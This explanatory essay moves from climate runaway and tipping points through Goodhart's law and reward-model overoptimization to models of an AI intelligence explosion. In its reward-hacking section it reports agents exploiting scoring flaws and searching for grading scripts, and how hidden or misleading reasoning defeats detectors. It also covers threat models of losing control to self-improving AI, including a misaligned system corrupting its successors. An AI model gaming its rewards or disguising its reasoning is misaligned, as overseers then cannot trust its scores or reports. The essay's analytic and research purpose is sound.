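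Earth keeps its water because rising air cools to below −60°C and loses almost all its moisture before reaching the height where sunlight can split water molecules. In simulations by Hansen's group, the cold no longer keeps water from reaching that height once the extra heating equals that from ten doublings of carbon dioxide. The brightening sun will provide that much heating in about two billion years. In Hansen's extreme scenario, people burn all fossil fuels within one or two centuries, which produces the equivalent of three doublings.

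Warming on Earth reinforces itself, but with a gain below one, meaning that each degree of warming directly causes less than one further degree. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2°C. That warming adds water vapour to the air, shrinks sea ice and makes clouds less reflective, all of which cause more warming. For a gain of g, the total is 1.2°C/(1 − g). Hansen puts g between 0.7 and 0.75, which gives a warming of 4 to 4.8°C. The IPCC's central estimate of 3°C corresponds to a gain of 0.6. RealClimate also puts the gain below one.

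This is only partly reassuring, because a gain of 0.9 would mean 12°C of warming per doubling. Earth's climate has also run away in the past. When carbon dioxide fell far enough, sea ice spread towards the tropics and reflected more sunlight, until the gain reached one and the planet froze over. Volcanoes later released enough carbon dioxide to melt ice near the equator, and warming then ran away until so little sea ice was left that the gain fell below one again. The last such freeze was about 600 million years ago, and the sun has since become 6% brighter, which makes another freeze implausible.

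Hansen once argued that burning all fossil fuels could cause runaway warming. In his 2009 book *Storms of My Grandchildren*, he based this partly on a climate model that broke down at 16 times the normal level of carbon dioxide. He now says the breakdown showed only that some process in the model was outside its range of validity. A simpler version showed that most feedbacks have a limited supply of what drives them. Water vapour is the exception, since the ocean can supply practically any amount, but the calculations for it don't produce a runaway either.

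Hansen has withdrawn his claim that growth can sustain itself without limit, but he still uses the word "runaway". In 2026 he redefined "runaway climate" as a climate past the point of no return, with devastating consequences that nobody can avoid. His main example is the collapse of ice sheets. That would be lock-in, and it could happen while the gain for the planet's temperature stayed well below one.

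### The dispute over "tipping point"

Critics have objected to the term "tipping point" almost since it became popular. In 2006 RealClimate warned that people who imagine a single tipping point tend to assume, wrongly, either that nothing will happen until the world reaches it or that nothing will help afterwards. Robert Kopp and colleagues have since argued that talk of tipping points confuses people. Hansen objects that researchers now apply the term to many changes that would reverse if the warming did, so he prefers "point of no return" for those that would not.

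Physics also gives a reason not to treat the climate as a whole as a runaway process. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so each tonne adds about the same amount of warming, however much has already been emitted. When net emissions reach zero, warming nearly stops. The ocean is still absorbing heat and adjusting to the warmer climate, which pushes surface temperatures up, but oceans and plants also keep removing carbon dioxide, and the two effects roughly cancel. Reaching net zero could therefore halt warming at 3°C as well as at 1.5°C, although conditions at 3°C would remain much worse.

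Tipping-point researchers can accept this, because their claim is about parts of the climate, such as an ice sheet, which can go on melting after the average temperature has stopped rising. They also don't claim that there is a single threshold. The Earth Commission says that the risks increase with each tenth of a degree, which is a reason to act both before and after any particular threshold is crossed.

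The overshoot results are a more direct argument against fatalism. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, who worked on the study with Ritchie, says that there is "always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Similarly, Grant Allen, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Manchester, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of climate tipping points* that it may be inaccurate to think of these shifts as sudden and irreversible, at least over periods of several years. But Steven Lade, another researcher, told Mongabay that people could easily misread the overshoot results as permission to do nothing for a century.

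The critics are right that a single threshold for the whole climate is misleading, but their objections don't count against the evidence on ice sheets or reefs. People can still stop the overall warming, though parts of the climate may change permanently before they do.

### How writers on AI use the comparison

Kasirzadeh uses greenhouse gases to illustrate her accumulative path to catastrophe. Each emission seems minor, but together they can change the climate significantly and perhaps irreversibly. She suggests that smaller harms from AI could add up similarly. She also gives the example of nuclear weapons, where each addition to the stockpile slightly raises the risk of a catastrophic war.

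The comparison works only if the harms last. Carbon dioxide piles up because people emit it faster than nature removes it, and harms from AI will pile up only if they arrive faster than societies can repair them. A company might restore its hacked computers in a week, whereas lost trust in elections might take decades to return. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but we can't tell from the comparison whether the damage will outpace them. The harms also have no common unit, so nobody can add a faked video to a lost job the way they can add tonnes of carbon dioxide from cars and power stations.

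The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Kasirzadeh, contrasts climate change with nuclear weapons. Climate change continues a centuries-long expansion of old technologies and results from small effects of everyone's choices. Nuclear weapons came from an unpredictable scientific breakthrough, and a handful of powerful actors control them. AI has features of both, because huge numbers of people use it but only a few companies build the most capable systems. At least while so few companies build them, slowing those systems down would require agreement among far fewer people than cutting emissions does.

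*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on world politics from Cambridge University Press, links the two subjects through uncertainty. It argues that people are entangled with the natural and technological processes they try to change, and cannot act on them from outside. People also can't reliably predict future technologies, because knowing enough to predict one would probably let society develop it right away. Uncertainty is a good reason for modesty about forecasts, but it doesn't by itself show that growth will outrun control, since growth could also stop sooner than anyone expects.

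The comparison understates one danger of AI. Carbon dioxide emissions don't help people emit more, although the warming they cause can release more carbon through feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. AI systems, however, may help people build more capable AI systems. If so, AI could be a runaway process, unlike accumulating emissions.

Greenhouse gases are also much easier to monitor than AI. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a few well-placed stations can track its global concentration in a unit that everyone accepts. AI has no equivalent measure. Developers can count the computing power they use, but they have to infer from tests what a system can do and what it will do.

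The gas also does not respond to attempts to control it, and it absorbs the same radiation whether or not anyone measures it. The people who emit it do respond, and the Cambridge chapter quotes the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert's remark that the human feedback may be the most unpredictable of all. For example, a firm under pressure to report lower emissions may move its dirtiest work to a supplier, leaving total emissions unchanged. But the concentration in the air still reflects total emissions, whatever the firm reports. With AI, the systems themselves may also adapt, because developers train them to score well on the measures used to judge them.

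## Goodhart's law: how controls fail under stronger optimization

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark behind Goodhart's law in 1975, at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he was discussing monetary targeting, then a new doctrine, and later called the line a "throwaway remark". He suggested that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises with a certain measure of money, so it limits that measure. Banks and borrowers can then switch to kinds of credit that the measure leaves out, so spending can keep rising while the measure stays on target.

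*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the kind of regularity Goodhart warned about may be real rather than a coincidence, but depends heavily on the institutions in place when people collected the data. A response guided by such a regularity can fail when the regularity breaks down, even if the response has plenty of capacity.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy.

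In the regressional type, people who pick the highest scores also pick the largest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better players than average, but their ability is less exceptional than their height. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but anyone who knows roughly how noisy the proxy is can discount the scores accordingly.

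In the extremal type, the proxy leaves the range in which it worked. For example, a wind gauge's reading may be a good guide to damage up to the speed the gauge was built for, but too low in stronger winds, where the damage is worse than the reading suggests.

In the causal type, people's actions change the relationship. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but if people build enough of them in one place, the windmills slow the wind.

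The adversarial type involves other people with their own goals. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

The extremal type most naturally produces a threshold. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to some boundary, and the proxy plus a different constant beyond it. Suppose the goal equals the proxy up to 100 but is 50 lower than the proxy above that. Raising the proxy from 90 to 100 improves the goal by 10, but raising it from 100 to 101 lowers the goal by 49. Someone who has only seen values below 100 can't discover this drop by collecting more values in that range. This is why *Embedded Agency* calls extremal failure harder to anticipate than the regressional type.

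The failure can also be gradual. A straight line fitted to a slightly curved relationship may be accurate enough within the observed range but increasingly wrong further outside it.

The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to two of the four types, saying that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. The objection to the regressional type is fair, and it matters for control. In the basketball example, selecting harder on height gives disappointing results but not worse ones, whereas in the cobra story a bigger reward would presumably have meant more cobras. Regressional failure stays this mild only if very large errors are rare enough.

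### When large errors are common

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether this happens depends on how common large errors in the measure are. The paper models the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and examines what happens to G when people keep only the options with the highest M. Optimization pressure increases as people become more selective.

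Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An option that scores m above average is then better than average by

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

where Var is the variance. If the error varies half as much as the goal, measured by standard deviation, the fraction is 0.8, so an option that scores 4 above average is on average 3.2 better. A higher score always means a better option, however selective people are. The correlation between proxy and goal among the top options does shrink, but extremely slowly. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula, if the error varies a tenth as much as the goal, the correlation remains useful until people select more harshly than one option in 5 × 10^21.

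With other kinds of error, selection stops helping far sooner. For example, suppose a goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that picking at random gives 0.5 on average, and two invented proxies measure it with different errors. The first proxy's errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. The second's follow a power law, in which every error is at least 0.1 and each doubling in size makes an error about 5.7 times rarer. Both proxies look good, with correlations to the goal of 0.94 and 0.89 respectively.

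If people keep the top 10% of options ranked by either proxy, the goal averages about 0.90. With the first proxy, the average stays at 0.90 however much more selective they become. With the second, it falls to 0.64 if they keep only the top one in 730, and to 0.52, barely better than picking at random, if they keep only the top one in 88,000.

To score above 10, a worthless option needs an error of more than 10, while a perfect one needs an error of more than 9. With exponential errors, the perfect option is about 22,000 times as likely to score above 10, and the ratio is the same for a threshold of 100. With power-law errors, it is only 30% more likely to score above 10, and 2.5% more likely to score above 100. A very high score with power-law errors therefore shows that the error is large but gives almost no information about how well the option meets the goal.

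A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective people can safely be. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99, they shouldn't keep less than the top 14%, and to keep just the top 1% they need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since it gives a limit of 52% for the second proxy above, which works best at about 10%. But it does show that strong selection can be unsafe even when the correlation is high.

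If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, stronger selection makes the proxy more reliable. When a few options are thousands of times better than the rest, a very high score probably comes from one of them.

All these results assume that the error doesn't depend on the goal, which is often false. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With normal distributions, pushing the proxy up still pushes the goal up without limit, as long as the goal varies more than the error. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors, and there the goal falls to its minimum. Oddly, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster in this case. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², doubling the cutoff for the proxy divides the expected goal by four, and if it falls as 1/x³, by eight.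 So people can't judge how dangerous a proxy is from the tail of its errors alone.

Feedback between a system and its users can create errors of this kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually gets used to whatever it shows. Their proxy captured the user's underlying taste correctly but understated how easily the recommendations would shift it. Across the algorithms they tried, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But of 100,000 algorithms, the one that did best on the proxy scored 986 on real satisfaction, while the best available scored 56,539. They built the example to illustrate the point and don't claim it is strong evidence about real platforms.

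### Reward models and distance penalties

Developers rely on proxies when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model is reliable mainly for answers like those in its training data. Developers therefore usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over all possible answers, where P is the chatbot's probability of giving an answer after training and Q is its probability before. The divergence is zero if training leaves every probability unchanged.

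Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty does not guarantee a more useful chatbot if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a fraction 1/t² of the original chatbot's answers score above t, and training raises that fraction to 10/t. The average reward then rises by at least 10, whatever t is. For t = 1,000, this changes one answer in a hundred and gives a KL divergence of about 0.08, while for t = 1,000,000 it changes one answer in 100,000 and gives a divergence of about 0.00015. The chatbot can thus behave almost as before and be no more useful, while its average reward is arbitrarily high.

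However, Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are thin-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the penalty makes the chatbot more and more useful. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text and searching for strings with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. A chatbot that used the best string they found 1% of the time would move about 13 units of KL divergence from the original and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

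So Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this particular disaster in the reward models they tested. Even with heavy tails, their proof shows only that such failures exist, and training may not find them. But they think the errors of real reward models probably do depend on the goal, so the reassuring half of their result may not apply either.

### How far optimization can go before it backfires

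Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model fails as optimization gets stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the judgements to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed. The models were of the GPT-3 generation, far behind current ones.

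In the simplest method, best-of-n, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues write d for its square root, and found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how fast the benefit wears off. They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

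With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.6 at d = 1, peaks at 0.8 at d = 2, falls back to 0.6 at d = 3, and reaches zero at d = 4. In general, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so doubling d from its best value always erases the entire gain. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so someone who watches only the proxy sees steady progress throughout.

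The decline is also easy to miss at first. At d = 2.5, which is 25% past the peak, the gold score has dropped by only 6%. If d doubles every four months, the score loses the first quarter of its gain in the 2.3 months after the peak and the rest in the next 1.7 months.

Whether d grows that fast depends on the method. It grows fairly slowly in best-of-n, where d = 2 means picking from about 150 answers and d = 4 means picking from about 24 million. Even if people doubled the number of answers every month, getting from the peak to zero would take more than 17 months.

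In reinforcement learning, the distance d from the starting model grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The fitted curve for the gain is R = d(α − β ln d), which falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. A training run that peaks at 1,000 steps would therefore lose everything it gained by about 2,700 steps.

The gold score fell even though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in reward models. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall either, because with such errors a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when people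 would have preferred short ones.

When Gao and colleagues optimized a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is evidence that a proxy doesn't always fail sooner when a more capable system optimizes it, but they compared only two sizes, and a gold model can't reproduce human raters' errors.

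### Sudden falls and deliberate hacking

Other early experiments, by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt in 2022, found that capability did matter. They varied the size of an agent's model, its training time, how finely it could act and how clearly it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Some settings showed phase transitions, in which the agent's behaviour changed once its capability passed a certain point and the true reward dropped sharply. A smooth curve fitted to weaker agents wouldn't predict such a drop.

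Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Kwa and colleagues mention a racing-game agent from 2016 that scored highly without completing the course. An agent can find such a trick by trial and error. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be capable of actively manipulating a proxy, but warned that later systems might be, and that the fitted curves might then no longer hold.

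Current agents can find and exploit flaws in their scoring, at least when someone asks them to. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark with thousands of recorded agent runs on computer tasks. In 3,632 of these runs, an agent told to hack the task did so and collected the reward. Researchers can use these recordings to test how well people catch hacking, but not to measure how often agents hack on their own, because these agents were told to.

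The researchers trained a small detector on a laptop. When they set it to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of the hacks. When they hid the agents' written reasoning, leaving only the commands and their output, it caught 9%. A version they trained without the reasoning caught 23%. The benchmark's own judge, the much larger model GPT-5.4, also did worse without the reasoning. With the instructions to hack removed, it caught 62% of hacks when it could read the reasoning and 44% when it couldn't.

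Hacks were easy to spot when an agent searched for the scripts that would check its work. Most of the hacks missed by the detector that could not see the agent's reasoning looked like ordinary file browsing. Written reasoning is therefore a useful proxy for what an agent is doing, but Belenky and colleagues note that an adversary could delete or change it. If developers trained agents against such a detector, the agents might learn to write innocent explanations while continuing to hack. That hacking would also distort the test scores used to judge AI systems.

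### Repairing the proxy or stopping early

People don't have to keep using a proxy after it fails. They can repair it, or they can stop optimizing while it still works.

In RLHF, developers can repair the proxy by collecting fresh human judgements of the chatbot's latest answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve for reinforcement learning implies if developers do this k times, at equal distances along the way:

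R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

This is the same curve stretched by a factor of k, so with ten rounds of repair the peak is ten times as far out. They hadn't tested this formula and expected it to fail when the rounds became very short.

If the formula holds, repair works as long as people can do it often enough. When d grows steadily, they can retrain at fixed intervals. When d doubles every four months, they have to double the rate of retraining every four months to stay at the same point on the curve. As with contact tracing or firefighting, capacity has to grow at least as fast as the process. Retraining also requires enough judgements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

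A flawed measure is harder to repair when an adversary is exploiting it. Replacing a wind gauge with a better one provokes no response, but closing a loophole in a cobra bounty leads breeders to look for the next one. Whoever runs the bounty then has to keep finding loopholes faster than the breeders do.

Developers can also make the proxy more robust in advance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more data reduced β, which moves the peak further out. According to Kwa and colleagues, capping the reward prevents the disaster they describe, because no single answer can then score high enough to outweigh the penalty for favoring it. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies. Averaging them works well if their errors are thin-tailed and independent, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error can dominate the average, so the median would be safer.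 No combination helps much if all the proxies have the same flaw.

Early stopping works if people can measure the real goal while they optimize. People who use the distance penalty still need that measurement to know where to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although they caution that this may depend on the settings.

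If the curve is smooth, people can estimate where the peak is before they reach it, using a few accurate measurements of the real goal at small distances. In the example with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score at d = 1 is 0.6 rather than the 0.8 a straight line would give, so the curve is already bending well before the peak. But the curve doesn't bend before a sudden fall like those in the 2022 agent experiments, so measurements taken before the fall give no warning.

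Delay also matters. Suppose that d doubles every four months, and that a team checks the real goal once a month, takes another month to analyse the results and notices a loss only when a quarter of the gain is gone. The loss reaches that size 2.3 months after the peak. In the worst case, this happens just after a check, and the team finds out two months later, when the whole gain has disappeared.

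*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. According to the paper, training always leaves some gap between what developers want and what a system does, and without a precise description of this gap, nobody can tell whether it is harmless or disastrous. The paper adds that a disastrous gap is plausibly the default.

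The first part of this argument is convincing for sudden failures but too strong as a general claim, since Gao and colleagues predicted a curve well beyond their data. The step to "default" is weaker still. The results on tails show that the outcome depends on the kind of error, and not knowing the kind is no reason to assume the worst. The argument for a limit is better where a failure would be irreversible, because developers relying on early stopping would get no second attempt. But a limit helps only if it lies below the breaking point. If nobody can locate that point, developers would have to stay close to what they have already tested and give up whatever further optimization might have gained.

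## The case that AI research could become a self-sustaining reaction

Developers can decide how far to optimize an AI system, but they may have much less control over the pace of progress if AI systems take over AI research. Writers who expect a sudden loss of control think such research could sustain and accelerate itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) introduced the idea with the story of the first nuclear reactor. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retold the story in the online supplements to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

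### The first nuclear reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms unless they escape or something else absorbs them. The reaction's feedback gain is its multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the factor below one. On 2 December the team pulled out a rod a few inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as expected with a factor below one. Fermi then ordered the rod pulled out another 12 inches and predicted that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.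 Those 14 doublings amount to about a 16,000-fold increase, though Fermi estimated the final power at only about half a watt, according to *Piles of piles* (2020).

The individual neutrons behaved just as they had before. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, one of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the reaction goes from petering out to running away as the factor moves smoothly from just below one to just above it.

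Fermi could control the pile because some of its neutrons were released late. With every absorber removed, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, according to the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. The doubling time was two minutes, so a generation took about a tenth of a second on average.

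Most neutrons are much faster than that. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) explains that "prompt" neutrons emerge within a trillionth of a second of the split. About 0.6% are "delayed" because they come from the later breakdown of the fragments. These few must emerge more than ten seconds late on average to raise the average generation to a tenth of a second. The reaction in Fermi's pile could not grow without them, because the pile's factor for prompt neutrons alone was 0.9946. Each chain of prompt neutrons died out, and growth had to wait for delayed neutrons to start new chains.

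Yudkowsky estimates that if the prompt neutrons alone had had a factor of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The 16,000-fold increase would then have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes, or 14 seconds if his estimate of the doubling time is ten times too short. By the delay limit given earlier, a response proportional to the last reading can be almost three minutes late when the pile doubles every two minutes, but only 0.14 seconds late when it doubles every tenth of a second.

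Raising the pile's factor by another 0.6%, an uncomfortably small margin, would have let the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves. A reactor therefore has two thresholds very close together, one where the reaction starts to grow and a second where it can grow without the delayed neutrons.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another of the supplements, credits the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding, since the experiment had few of the usual safety measures. This is mostly right, but according to the Smyth Report, the early calculations put the multiplication factors somewhat too low, and the pile reached the threshold when the team had built only part of the planned structure. The team caught the error by taking measurements during construction. After each layer, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron count. The result fell as the pile approached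 the threshold, and by late November the curve showed that the pile would reach it at about the 56th layer.

### I. J. Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument about AI in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

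Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. Good (1962) had also noted that a selfish machine might not design its own replacement, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good's argument does not establish how much better each machine will be than the last. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, for example, the total improvement stays limited even though every machine designs a better one. His conclusion depends on something like the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

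Yudkowsky gives an example in which reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If work w improves a machine by the natural logarithm of w, then 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 6.91. Adding those 6.91 units to the original work raises the improvement to 6.915, and repeating the process keeps it there. He calls this outcome, in which the gain is below one, an "intelligence fizzle".

If the gain is slightly above one, he expects an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually double every one to twelve months.

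Yudkowsky's third case is an "intelligence explosion", in which the AI is "prompt critical", meaning that it can use its gains right away, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Part of his evidence for large returns is human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence had required far more evolution than the last. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified".

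Chip factories therefore correspond to delayed neutrons in this comparison. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. They expect AI to automate the software loop first, which also has the shortest time lags. If that loop can sustain itself, AI research may go straight to the fast kind of growth. If it cannot, the slower loops could still push the total gain above one, as the delayed neutrons did in Chicago.

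### When growth speeds itself up

The usual mathematical model of this feedback is the growth equation introduced earlier, dA/dt = kA^r, with A as some measure of AI capability and k as a constant. The effect of r follows from how long A takes to double. Each small increase dA takes dA/(kA^r) of time, and adding these up from A to 2A gives a doubling time of

D = A^(1−r) × (2^(1−r) − 1) / ((1 − r)k)

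when r is not equal to one. The current size of A enters only through A^(1−r). Doubling A therefore multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(1−r). This multiplier is one when r = 1, above one when r is smaller and below one when r is larger, which is why growth is exponential in the first case, slower in the second and faster in the third.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the total time grows without limit.

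| r | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 242 months | 968 months |
| 1 | 120 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 70 months | 17 months |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. The first two doublings take 26 months with r = 0.8, 24 months with r = 1 and 22 months with r = 1.2.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models derive r from the economics of research. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

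dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ, which is at most one, measures the returns to parallel effort. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the speed of research. β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as A rises. In that case the exponent on A, 1 − β, is below one, so growth is slower than exponential when the number of researchers is fixed.

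The feedback appears once AI systems do the research. Let A be their computational efficiency, and let C be the amount of computing power they use. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, because more efficient systems do more work on the same computers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β.

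For example, the invented values λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.2. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, and research goes 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as fast. But the next doubling requires 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much research as the last one, so it takes 1.41/1.62, or 0.87, times as long. This is the multiplier in the example above.

Other authors use r for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.4 in this example. The cut-off is the same, because λ/β is above one exactly when 1 + λ − β is, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The ratio is also the closest thing in this model to a multiplication factor. If the research workforce is twice as large throughout, A eventually doubles λ/β more times than it otherwise would. When λ/β is above one, doubling the workforce therefore more than doubles efficiency, which enlarges the workforce again.

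This model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of AI systems. Ord thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the simple version holds computing power constant and assumes that AI does all the research. Whether λ is greater than β is a separate, empirical question about AI research.

### A minimum generation time

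If r is above one, the equation has a vertical asymptote, a date by which A becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. His paper, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, shows what would have to be true for it to happen. In the equation, every improvement contributes to research immediately. But somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one, so improvements come in rounds, each of which takes a generation time.

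If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite at every date and has no vertical asymptote, however large the improvements are.

Growth can still be faster than exponential with a minimum generation time. Suppose capability, A, starts at one and each year's round adds A². The values are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. The equation dA/dt = A² has the same growth rule without the delay, and A reaches infinity after one year. With the delay, capability only doubles in the first year, but it still grows more than three-million-fold within five years.

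Ord's general result covers rounds of varying length. If the nth round takes time T_n and adds ΔA_n to A, then A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the sum of all the T_n is finite and the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite. Large improvements therefore cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If T_n = 1/n, for example, the total time is infinite, so there is no vertical asymptote however much A grows in each round. If T_n = 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and even additions as small as 1/n are enough to produce an asymptote.

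In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where the generation time does shrink fast enough. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and that each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the research. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the vertical asymptote comes after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed never becomes infinite. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and after that speed doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year.

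Ord considers it plausible that growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds of improvement, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. The time a round takes depends on what AI is improving. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving a model's main training run could take months. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

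His result removes the mathematical infinity, but it does little to show that people would stay in control, since the threshold for losing control is a finite size or speed. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Why its holders expect control to fail

Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the development of AI capabilities more than the work that keeps them safe. Ord's examples of what could fall behind are safety research, deliberation within AI companies, and society's ability to understand what is happening and respond. Capabilities would also jump further between releases, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A single AI system with the wrong goals could also deliberately corrupt all its successors.

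Delayed neutrons gave Fermi time, but the reaction in his pile also grew by only 0.06% per generation. A new AI system may differ from its predecessor by much more than that. If each system takes six months to build and is twice as capable as the last, people get only one chance to examine the system per doubling. AI research could cross the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction in a single round, even though each round is slow.

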